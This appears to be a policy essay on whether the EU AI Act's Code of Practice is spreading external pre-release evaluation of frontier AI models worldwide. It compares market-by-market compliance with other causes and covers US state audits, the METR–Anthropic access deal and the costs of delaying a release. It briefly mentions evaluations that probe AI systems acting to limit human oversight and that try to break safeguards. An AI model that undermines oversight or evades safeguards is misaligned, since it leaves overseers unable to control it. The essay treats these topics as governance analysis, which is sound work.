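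Evidence of the Act's influence abroad is mixed so far. In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa thinks the Act could remain a distinctly European measure because the other large economies are unconvinced. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) lists some signs of influence, including a law in Colorado and a bill in Brazil. He adds that South Korea's law and Japan's bill concentrate on innovation and avoid the EU Act's stricter requirements. None of these examples shows another government adopting the Code's expectation of outside testing.

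In a separate argument, Almada and a co-author, Anca Radu, say that other countries and companies may adopt the Act's product-safety form, with its technical requirements and documentation, but protect rights only partly or not at all. The Act takes this form largely because the EU can legislate only within the powers its member states have given it, which mostly concern the single market, although the EU also wanted the Act to protect fundamental rights. Almada worries that if those protections are lost or weakened, the spread of the Act could undermine the EU's own aim of promoting trustworthy AI.

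Something similar could happen to external evaluation. A developer might announce that outsiders test all its models in every market, but give evaluators four weeks with the least restricted version in Europe and three days with the finished product elsewhere. External testing would then have spread without most of what makes it useful, and a customer reading the announcement could hardly tell.

Almada and Radu also doubt that the Act is always stricter than the rules other countries may adopt, so a company that meets it might still have to do more to comply in Brazil or South Korea. This doubt matters less for frontier models, because it concerned AI systems outside the Act's high-risk category, and the EU's expectations for frontier models are comparatively demanding.

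### Reasons to do the minimum

Companies sometimes do more than a rule requires for fear of falling short. They have less to fear with external evaluation, because breaking this voluntary commitment is not in itself a ground for a fine. If companies have only moderate reason to do the full evaluation in Europe, they have even less reason to do it where nobody has asked for it.

The Code's wording on access and time is also loose. A cautious company will give evaluators generous access and time to avoid a dispute with the AI Office, but a company under commercial pressure will look for the least demanding reading it can defend, and competitors will notice if the Office accepts it. Outside the EU, no equivalent office can object, so the least demanding option is to skip external evaluation.

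Vagueness in the Code can also weaken the case for complying market by market. If a company has already reduced its European evaluation to a short exercise with evaluators it knows well, it saves very little by leaving the exercise out elsewhere, so the practice might spread easily. The market-by-market view is therefore most convincing when companies take the Code's terms seriously, because the demanding evaluations that result are expensive to extend worldwide, and these evaluations also matter most for safety.

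### Pressure from Washington

Most frontier developers outside China are American, and their own government has become hostile to EU digital rules. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump revoked the previous administration's safety mandate and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation, according to a mid-2025 account from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Almada noted in March 2025 that another presidential action soon after the order signalled an interest in pushing back against European regulation that the administration considered "unfair". The hostility has lasted. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, from June 2026, people in Washington came to see Brussels as a regulator that targets American firms. Many Americans regarded the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on how platforms moderate content,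 as an affront to the First Amendment.

This gives a developer in California less reason to present a European practice as its standard for American customers. The developer may want government contracts or the administration's support in a dispute with the Commission, and volunteering to follow EU rules at home presumably helps with neither. Bradford described exporters that lobby their own governments to copy EU rules. Almada points out that the same companies can lobby against EU standards if they find them too cumbersome or can comply by making separate products.

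This evidence supports only limited conclusions. The American complaints are about content moderation and the treatment of American companies, and a government that objects to those may still accept outside tests for biological weapons. A developer could also keep testing everywhere but stop citing the EU as the reason, in which case the Brussels effect would continue but be harder to see. Politicians in Washington also disagree with one another. CEPA reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a spending bill, so developers still had to reckon with rules from American states.

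### The EU's own retreat

A company might also hold back because it expects the EU to soften its rules, which was a reasonable expectation in mid-2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause, a Czech deputy minister wanted more time for companies, and Spain's digital minister spoke of synchronising clocks. CEPA thought a delay of 12 to 24 months was most likely, both for the rules on high-risk systems and for the duties on general-purpose models. But Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, insisted that the deadline of 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models would stand.

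Her forecast about that deadline came true only for the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus moved the date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

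The official reasons for the delay help explain why it did not extend to frontier models. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union blames the late arrival of technical standards for high-risk systems and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Neither problem arises in the same way for frontier models, which already have the Code in place of standards and the AI Office in place of national authorities. Much of the relief also depends on company size, and few frontier developers are likely to qualify. For example, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, includes simplified documentation requirements for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

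The Omnibus brought more supervision for the largest developers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would typically include a developer's own chatbot. The National Law Review compares the Office's new powers with those of competition regulators, because the powers include inspections and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The new role covers finished systems, not the underlying models, but a developer that wants to skimp on its evaluations now has to deal with the same office on more matters. When the Commission's powers over the models took effect a few days later, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

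So neither Washington's pressure nor the simplification drive has loosened the formal duties on general-purpose models, though they may have changed what companies expect. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and gave companies that had put off their preparations another 16 months. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, dismisses the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* as "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought itself time. If critics like her keep demanding deeper cuts, a developer might choose Europe-only arrangements that it can cancel later over a worldwide practice that it would have to dismantle in public.

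### What companies would do if the view is right

If developers comply market by market, they would often stagger their launches, releasing a model in the United States and elsewhere as soon as their own staff had finished testing it, and in the EU some weeks later, when the outside evaluators were done. Models never offered in the EU would get no external evaluation, or a shorter one with shallower access. In the EU, signatories would treat 20 business days as the most time they need to give evaluators, and would often use the exemptions for similarly safe models and for failed searches for evaluators.

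Engler sorts duties by how burdensome they are, which leads to a more specific prediction that isn't part of the rival view. Companies would adopt the easy, reusable parts of compliance everywhere, such as a written risk framework, record-keeping and a template for reports. They would do the parts that take time and effort for each model only in Europe. A company's policies might then look the same everywhere while its testing differed between markets.

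Outside testing would likely also change with EU politics. If the AI Office became stricter, only testing for the European release would improve. If the EU weakened the Code, outside testing would shrink quickly, because the companies would never have made it part of how they develop models.

A late European launch proves little by itself. Companies also hold products back from the EU because of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, so one would have to show that external evaluation caused the delay. The lack of any mention of external evaluation in a company's public documents is weak evidence too, because the Code requires signatories to publish so little. Models that a signatory sells only outside the EU offer a much better test, as they do for the rival view. If the company has outsiders examine those models as thoroughly as its European releases, the market-by-market view is wrong about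 that company, whatever the reason for the testing.

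## The case that external evaluation spread for other reasons

Even if every frontier developer had outsiders test its models in the same way on every continent, EU law might have contributed little to the practice. The companies could have started before the EU asked, learned the practice from the same few evaluators, or responded to pressure from their own governments, customers and critics.

Ben Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) provides a theory for this view. It contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a concept from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which governments face the same problem, are very unsure which instruments will work, and have no central authority to set the rules. Each government chooses its own priorities and instruments, watches how the others' choices turn out, and copies what seems to work in circumstances like its own.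 Over time they may converge on the same rules, or keep different ones because their circumstances differ.

Suppose a British institute finds that testers miss dangerous abilities when they have only three days with a model. The EU's AI Office, a regulator in California and the developers might all read the results and allow three weeks from then on. Testing would then look the same everywhere, but the EU would have learned from the British results just as the others did.

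Crum places the two theories on a spectrum rather than treating them as opposites. The Brussels effect is at the extreme where everyone recognises the EU as the rule-setter.

### Why Crum expects a weaker Brussels effect

He argues in part that regulators could build on established law when they wrote the GDPR and the EU's rules on online hate speech, because the harms involved existed before the internet. With AI, regulators are much less sure what the risks are, let alone how to control them. Companies also want rules because they can't win enough trust for their products by themselves.

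Crum also thinks the structure of the AI market makes a Brussels effect less likely. Network effects helped a few internet platforms to dominate, but users can switch between AI models with little trouble. Intermediaries such as carmakers and software firms adapt AI to particular customers, and governments, which are large customers themselves, can impose their own specifications. He concludes that companies can easily offer different AI applications in different markets.

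This last argument fits applications better than frontier models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. Frontier AI is therefore closer to the concentrated platform industry than Crum's account of the wider market suggests.

His point about trust applies better here. A bank can't easily check whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon, and it has reason to discount what the developer says about its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that users, investors and insurers need independent experts because many of the relevant details are confidential and hard to interpret. That would be a reason to use outside testers in every market, regardless of EU regulation.

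Crum also objects to the AI Act itself. Apart from its bans, a register and some transparency duties, the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also contains two competing strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models centrally. Fines come only at the end of a long exchange between regulator and company. Crum doubts that other governments will model their own laws on one that leaves so much open.

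The Code has since filled in many of these details for external evaluation, so another government could now copy fairly precise terms on access, time and independence. Crum's article appeared a month after the final Code but discusses codes of practice only as a process that the Act provides for.

Crum's most useful prediction is that other governments' policies will affect EU rules as much as EU rules affect theirs. The companies and experts who help write a code of practice bring what they have learned in other markets, and Europe's standards bodies belong to transatlantic networks. One can partly check this forecast against the history of the Code.

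### Outside testing before the Code

The first draft of the Code, which called for independent testing before release, appeared in November 2024. By then some developers had been working with outside testers for more than a year. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had already "submitted its models to independent evaluators" (Amodei, 2023). That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models, which the company describes as the first of its kind.

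Governments then began testing models themselves. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started building its evaluation team in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* looks back on roughly its first year, in which it published results for four large language models and tested several others before release. The institute had no regulation to enforce, and companies that gave it access weren't complying with a British or European rule.

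In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after their release. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic had earlier let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the British institute shared its results with the American one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, saying it was important that such testing "happens at the national level". He gave American leadership as the reason, though a public statement is weak evidence of motive.

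The broadest agreement from this period is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the text. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

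The signatories promised to follow "current best practices", including external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also said their risk assessments should consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by independent third parties and their home governments. The word "current" suggests that the companies thought leading developers already used outside testing.

These dates make it very unlikely that the Code started the practice. They don't quite rule out EU influence, because the EU was negotiating rules for general-purpose models throughout 2023, and a developer might have invited outside testers partly to show that it didn't need a strict law.

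The early testing was also less thorough than the testing the Code describes. As late as January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave deeper access, it was usually under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and the developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. So outside testing had begun without the EU, but long evaluations with deep access were far from routine.

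### What the drafters took over and what they added

Under the Act, drafters of codes of practice are meant to take international approaches into account. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, concludes that the drafters designed the Code more to give legal weight to emerging norms than to export new rules through the Brussels effect. Prović works at the AI Office and co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Interface, a European think tank. She is hardly neutral, but one might have expected an AI Office official to give the EU more credit than this.

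A comparison of the texts mostly supports her:

- Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The Code also requires a framework, with tiers of risk. Prović points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had such policies.
- The British institute concentrated on chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks, AI systems that act in ways that might limit human oversight, and effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs. The four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider are nearly the same.
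- To find out what a model can really do, the institute retrained it for particular tasks, gave it software tools and tried to break its safeguards. The Code expects evaluators to use similar techniques.
- At Seoul, companies agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. Under the Code, this explanation goes into the Model Report.

Similar texts don't prove that one drafter copied another, since everyone involved drew on much the same research. But drawing on shared research is also how experimentalist governance should work, and it fits Crum's expectation that the EU would learn from others.

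The drafters made three important additions: they turned evaluation from something done "as appropriate" into the normal case, defined what makes an evaluator independent, and added a regulator who reads the results. They probably also made evaluations longer. The British institute described light and standard rounds of testing that each take one to two weeks, and an elevated round that can take several weeks and is used for large jumps in capability or worrying findings. The Code's example of 20 business days for most risks and methods is closest to the elevated round.

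An industry submission in the Bundestag lobby register, where organisations file the positions they put to German politicians, asked the drafters to clarify that external assessment was voluntary, since the Act allows internal or external testing. It would have been odd to argue against a duty that only described what companies already did.

The chairs borrowed from abroad and also hoped to influence practice there. In their statement, they call the chapter a possible starting point for global standards. If developers everywhere later adopted the Code's additions, earlier voluntary testing couldn't explain that part of the change.

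### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed in an essay that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The following month six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

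CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can withhold customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR may say so and publicly dispute the decision without revealing what was removed.

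NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far. Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and critics worry that the companies still choose their reviewers.

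Unlike the Code's external evaluation, the METR arrangement isn't tied to a launch in any market, and the METR team can look at the company's incidents and practices as well as its models. Anthropic compared it with the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks. A developer that only wanted to satisfy the AI Office would not need to go this far.

The timing allows for some EU influence, since the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect only weeks before the pledges. But the public discussion around the pledges was mostly about American concerns. In June 2026, Amodei had argued for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as the American aviation regulator must approve aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he cited the disruption that Anthropic's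 own Claude Mythos Preview model had caused in cybersecurity. The pledges also came amid wider alarm over break-ins by AI agents.

Anthropic also backed the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In Bradford's account, exporters back such laws so that their domestic rivals carry the same costs they do. But a company worried only about the technology would back them too, so Anthropic's support doesn't settle which view is right.

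### American rules for outsiders

American states have passed frontier AI laws of their own, and Illinois went furthest on outside scrutiny. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the bill's text to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

All three laws require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on the risks of new models. Only Illinois also requires an independent audit, with rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

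The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Outside evaluation of the model itself remains optional. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer need only disclose, when it releases a new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved.

If these audits have a European precedent, it may be a different law, the Digital Services Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens them to audits under that act. The resemblance does not establish influence, however, and the clearest models for SB 315 remain American.

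The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

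Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could produce a shared practice without a regulator. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent third-party evaluation. In June the president had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

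| Regime | Who must test or audit | What the outsider examines | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer and independent evaluators, with two exemptions | The model and its safeguards | Before release in the EU | None for breaking the Code alone; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nothing that the law makes compulsory | Report at or before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
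| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Nothing that the law makes compulsory | Report at or before release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer and an independent auditor | Compliance with the law and internal controls | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer and an independent auditor or evaluator | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | No common schedule | None |

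### Audits and evaluations

Auditing procedures is different from evaluating a model, so the fact that Illinois's outside check is compulsory by statute does not rank it above the other entries in the table.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that its own staff will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that the staff ran the tests, recorded the results and reported them to the right manager. The company might pass the audit even if the tests were too easy to reveal what the model could do. An external evaluator who designed harder tests could discover that problem, but might never learn that managers had ignored similar warnings about an earlier model.

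*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an independent party can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, since outsiders often can't tell. Such a review covers promises that no test of a model could verify, such as those about who must approve a release.

Brundage and colleagues argue for assessing AI models and the companies that build them together. They warn that even a rigorous evaluation of one model can mislead people about the risk from the company as a whole. Someone might steal a model, for example, or it might cause harm inside the company without ever going on sale. The audits they propose would therefore cover models, computing hardware and governance. They sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. The two highest levels, at which auditors would rely much less on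 what the company tells them, aren't yet feasible.

No regime is strictest on every count. The EU expects the most from outsiders who test a model before release, and fines under the Act could be far larger than those of the states. Illinois has the firmest duty to let outsiders examine a company's conduct. The accord calls for an independent board committee, although nobody can enforce it. California may be ahead of the EU on accrediting auditors, because Crowell & Moring mention new laws there that create a process for validating AI auditors, whereas the Code lets developers choose their evaluators.

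This makes it less clear that the EU's rules are the strictest, as Bradford's account requires. A developer that wanted one programme for all its markets would have to combine the EU's model tests with an Illinois audit, and perhaps with the accord's board committee. Bradford allows for such combinations, but only part of the resulting programme would come from Brussels. The EU's expectation for outside tests before release is still the most demanding of the five, however, so the Brussels effect remains possible there.

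### How the causes would show

Developers could test every model in the same way worldwide under either this explanation or a Brussels effect, but the timing of changes in testing should differ. If the EU is the cause, external testing should become more thorough around key EU dates, such as the publication of the Code in July 2025 and the start of enforcement in August 2026. If other causes dominate, it should become more thorough after a serious incident, a new agreement with a home government or a rival's pledge, and companies with few European customers should adopt it too.

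The terms of the testing are probably better evidence than the dates, because so much happened in the summer of 2026. Developers following the EU would apply the Code's terms even to models they will never sell in Europe. Developers that had learned mainly from METR, the government institutes or one another would copy other features, such as desks for evaluators and rights to dispute redactions, and would extend outside scrutiny to models that only their own staff use. If Crum is right about two-way influence, some of these features should later appear in a revised Code.

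A weakness of this view is that people can attribute almost any change to "other reasons" in hindsight. To argue against the Brussels effect, one has to identify the other cause and show that it was at work before the practice changed. The record from 2023 and 2024 provides this evidence for the start of outside testing, but it can't provide it for the stricter terms that the drafters added later.

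The reason a practice began may differ from the reason it lasts. The Seoul signatories can change their approach if they publicly explain why, and the accord carries no penalty. Under commercial pressure, a developer could cut back its voluntary testing in every market at once. If it did so but still gave evaluators the full four weeks before each European launch, the Code would explain why testing continued there, even though the company had started testing for other reasons.

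## Which parts of an evaluation can be limited to one market

Some people expect companies to follow one practice worldwide, and others expect them to comply market by market. They disagree mainly about Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, which holds when a company cannot cheaply keep two standards.

An external evaluation has several parts: a model, a test run, the evaluators' access, their findings, the safeguards the developer adds afterwards, a report, a published summary and a release date. A company can limit some of these to the EU by changing a setting or a date, but it can't limit others at all. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each part is divisible than whether the evaluation as a whole is.

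### The model and the test run

Suppose the Californian company sells a European edition of its new model, with an extra filter on the answers and one tool removed. If evaluators tested only that edition, a customer in Brazil would learn little from the results. The Code's glossary largely rules out such limited testing. Samwald and colleagues note there that one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Where the Code deals with assessing and reducing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

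Evaluators spend part of their time testing the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which the company often doesn't sell in Europe or anywhere else. Much of what they learn about its abilities holds for every edition the company makes from it.

The European Commission takes a similarly broad view in its guidelines on the Act, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the developer does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. On this view, a company that fine-tunes its model for Japanese customers still has the same model.

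A harder case, taken from the market-by-market view, is a developer that sells a plain version in Europe and a version with hacking tools in the United States. The glossary seems to cover the American version because it is more advanced. The developer could reply that a version it never offers in the EU adds nothing to the risk there. That argument is weak for cyber attacks, since someone in Texas can attack a hospital in Lyon. It is stronger for manipulation, where the harm may depend on who uses the product. Under the glossary, "model" also refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires", so the developer could dispute with the AI Office whether the American version is relevant.

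The glossary defines "model" much more narrowly, as a single version, when a developer compares two models to claim the exemption for similarly safe ones. A company could therefore release a deliberately weakened version in Europe, argue that it is no more dangerous than last year's model, and skip the external evaluation while selling the full version elsewhere. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept this, because both versions come from the same training run. The company would also be offering European customers a worse product than its competitors might.

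The test run is even harder to limit to one market than the model. If evaluators tested whether a model could break into a simulated company network, they would get the same result wherever the developer planned to sell it. The developer can skip the test for a model that it won't offer in Europe. But if it orders the test for a model that it sells everywhere, the results apply in every market.

Some tests are probably more specific to one market. An experiment on whether a model can change the political views of German volunteers may be a poor guide to its effect on voters in Indonesia, and safeguards that work in French may fail in a language with less training data. Appendix 3.2 also requires evaluations to match the tools and software that the developer expects people to use with the model, which can differ between markets. Results on weapons and hacking should carry over well to other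 markets if the evaluators had access to the strongest version of the model with its tools.

### Access and findings

The developer controls how much access evaluators get, so it can vary that access from one market to another. But if it launches the same model in two markets, it saves nothing by giving shallower access for one, because it has already given evaluators deep access for the other.

Access after release is easier to limit to one market. The Code's promise of free access for outside evaluators covers the most capable versions "made available on the market" and their least restricted counterparts. In the AI Act, "the market" means the EU market. A company that later sells an upgraded version only in the United States and Asia can therefore meet the wording of this promise by still offering evaluators the older European version.

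Findings, however, cannot be limited to one market. If evaluators report that a model helped a novice plan the production of a nerve agent, the company's managers will also know this when they decide whether to release it in Canada. They could try to keep the report within a European compliance team, much as Siegmann and Anderljung imagined companies separating their risk teams. But the engineers who would have to fix the problem work on the one underlying model, and both they and the people who decide on release need the report.

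The managers may still decide to do nothing outside Europe. Knowing the findings gives them a reason to act, and may expose the company to liability if they don't, but the evaluators can't make them act. So the worldwide view is right that the findings will spread within the company, but a further argument is needed to show that safer releases will follow.

Information from other markets also affects evaluation in Europe. Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one as grounds for updating a Model Report, and they don't limit these to events in the EU. A company that launches in the United States first can therefore hardly ignore what goes wrong there when it prepares its European release. An early launch elsewhere might even produce useful evidence about the model, although people there bear the risk.

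### Safeguards

When an evaluation finds a problem, the developer can often easily limit its response to Europe, but this depends on the safeguard. The examples in Measure 5.1 of the Code include some safeguards that are easy to limit this way and some that are not.

Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model for everyone, but a company can turn on filters for European accounts alone. It could also limit refusal training to one market, but it would then have to maintain and check two versions of the model, one that refuses certain requests and one that doesn't. It can also restrict access to vetted users in one region and open it to everyone in another.

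Security against theft, like the training data, can't usefully be limited to one market. Under the Code, signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the model's unreleased parameters, and they encrypt those copies. Protecting only the copies in Europe would be pointless, because a thief could take one from a data centre in Singapore and use it in Spain. Models whose parameters the developer publishes for download can't be restricted by market either, because the developer can't apply a filter to Europeans, or to anyone else, once they have the files.

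Regional filters are also less effective than they look. A person in Europe may reach the American service through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location, and an attacker outside Europe can reach it without one. Samwald and colleagues want safeguards that are robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model. The Model Report must also describe the versions that are on the market "and/or used" and how their safeguards and risks differ. A developer with a strict European version and a lax American one may therefore have to explain the difference to the AI Office.

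The most drastic response is to keep the model off the market. Measure 4.2 lists withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, all of which a company can do in the EU alone. But the measure also commits signatories to stop developing or using a model whose risks they find unacceptable, and the glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", without naming a place. Read literally, this means a signatory with an alarming result couldn't just cancel the European launch and carry on elsewhere. The developer would answer that the Code exists to show compliance with duties that apply only to models on the EU market. This answer seems fairly strong for a model that never reaches that market.

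### Reports, publication and dates

The Model Report can be limited entirely to the EU market, since only the AI Office needs to receive it. The Code also makes the report less work to write, because developers can cover several models in a single report when one model's report would make no sense without the others, and can refer to documents they have already sent to the AI Office.

A company can choose whether to publish an evaluation result, but it has little control over who reads it. A summary posted on its website for European readers can also be read in Nairobi. In practice, one jurisdiction's rule requiring publication makes the result available everywhere.

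Release dates are the easiest part to divide by market. All the relevant deadlines in the Code count back from the day the company places the model on the EU market. They cover the external evaluation, the Model Report, and the safety framework, and the company must approve the framework at least two weeks before that day. Launching in the United States a month earlier would not change any of these deadlines.

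Companies face the same choice after launch. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to require a new Model Report, it must finish the report and the assessment behind it before the change reaches the EU market. It could release the upgrade elsewhere in the meantime. Developers improve their models often, so European customers might be a few weeks behind several times a year.

### A worked example

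The example below illustrates how much money can depend on the release date. Its figures are invented, except for the length of the test (20 business days, or 28 calendar days), which comes from Samwald and colleagues.

Suppose an external test costs $3 million and takes 28 days, starting on the day the company had planned to launch its new model. The model will earn $5 million a day, 20% of it in the EU. If the company delays the launch everywhere until the test ends, it forgoes 28 × $5 million, or $140 million. If it delays only in the EU, it forgoes 28 × $1 million, or $28 million. Releasing the model elsewhere first is therefore worth $112 million.

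Suppose that three regimes each require an external test. Three separate tests cost $9 million. A single test that satisfies all three costs $4 million, since it must cover more than a test for one regime, and it saves the company $5 million. Christoph's argument for portable results relies on savings of this kind. The saving would matter to a compliance team, but it equals only about 30 hours of the company's sales outside the EU.

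The company may be able to launch elsewhere first and still order one test for all three regimes, as long as the other two accept results that arrive after the release. The saving from a shared test is a good reason to order only one, but not to delay the release in every market until the results arrive.

The $112 million depends on how many calendar days of testing remain on the planned launch date. If *d* is that number, *r* the daily revenue and *s* the EU's share of it, the gain from releasing first elsewhere is *d* × *r* × (1 − *s*).

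| Days of testing left at the planned launch | Cost of waiting everywhere | Cost of waiting only in the EU | Gain from releasing first elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $140 million | $28 million | $112 million |
| 14 | $70 million | $14 million | $56 million |
| 7 | $35 million | $7 million | $28 million |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the evaluators start four weeks earlier and finish before the planned launch, the gain disappears, because the company can release the model everywhere on the same day. The $5 million from a shared test, which was trivial next to that gain, is then the largest sum left in the calculation. Both views can therefore be right about the same company in different years, depending on how well it plans.

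Starting early has its own drawback, because the evaluators need something close to the final model. A company that keeps training until the week before launch can't give them that a month ahead. The Code doesn't require the company to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate, so the evaluators could run their long tests on a nearly finished version, and the company could use quicker checks to show that later training changed little. If the later training did add a dangerous ability, the earlier results would no longer be enough, and the company would have to test again, which would put it back in the upper rows of the table.

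The example leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all favour the same side:

- Some of the revenue is only late, and some of it replaces what customers would have paid for the company's older model. Both make waiting cheaper than the table suggests.
- A competitor that launches during those four weeks may win customers for good, which makes waiting more expensive.
- Running two launches costs money. A bank with staff in Frankfurt and New York may refuse to adopt a model that half of them can't use.
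- The evaluators might find something serious after the model has been on sale elsewhere for three weeks. A 2% chance of a $5.6 billion loss, from lawsuits and a worldwide withdrawal for instance, would cancel the whole $112 million.
- Other governments might also insist on results before release. The company could then no longer earn the other 80% of its revenue while it waited.

The result also depends on how much the model earns. If it earned $100,000 a day, releasing it elsewhere first would gain the company only $2.24 million, less than it would save with a shared test. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model presumably expects to earn far more than that, so the release date should matter more to most frontier developers than the cost of the test.

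### One document for two regimes

Documents look like the easiest part of compliance to standardise worldwide. METR's example framework, a template safety policy for an imaginary frontier developer, is a useful test of this because METR wrote it to match two sets of rules. METR based it mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and in November 2025 added the requirements of California's SB 53. Colours and footnotes show where each passage comes from.

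Much of the template needed only a footnote to cover both the Code and SB 53. Both call for a developer to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, state what safeguards apply, protect the model's parameters from theft, plan for incidents, and review the framework at least once a year. A company can write one passage on each of these subjects and use it in both the EU and California.

Where the two differ, METR mostly keeps the stricter rule or adds the two together:

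| Subject | Code of Practice | SB 53, as METR presents it | METR's combined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Normally test the model before its EU release | The developer describes how it uses third parties | Test the model, with the Code's two exemptions |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | Two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Both deadlines |
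| Publication | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and model report, at or before release | Framework and model report, at or before release |
| Risks from use inside the company | Part of the wider risk assessment and Model Report | A summary for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A report every three months to that office and the EU's AI Office |

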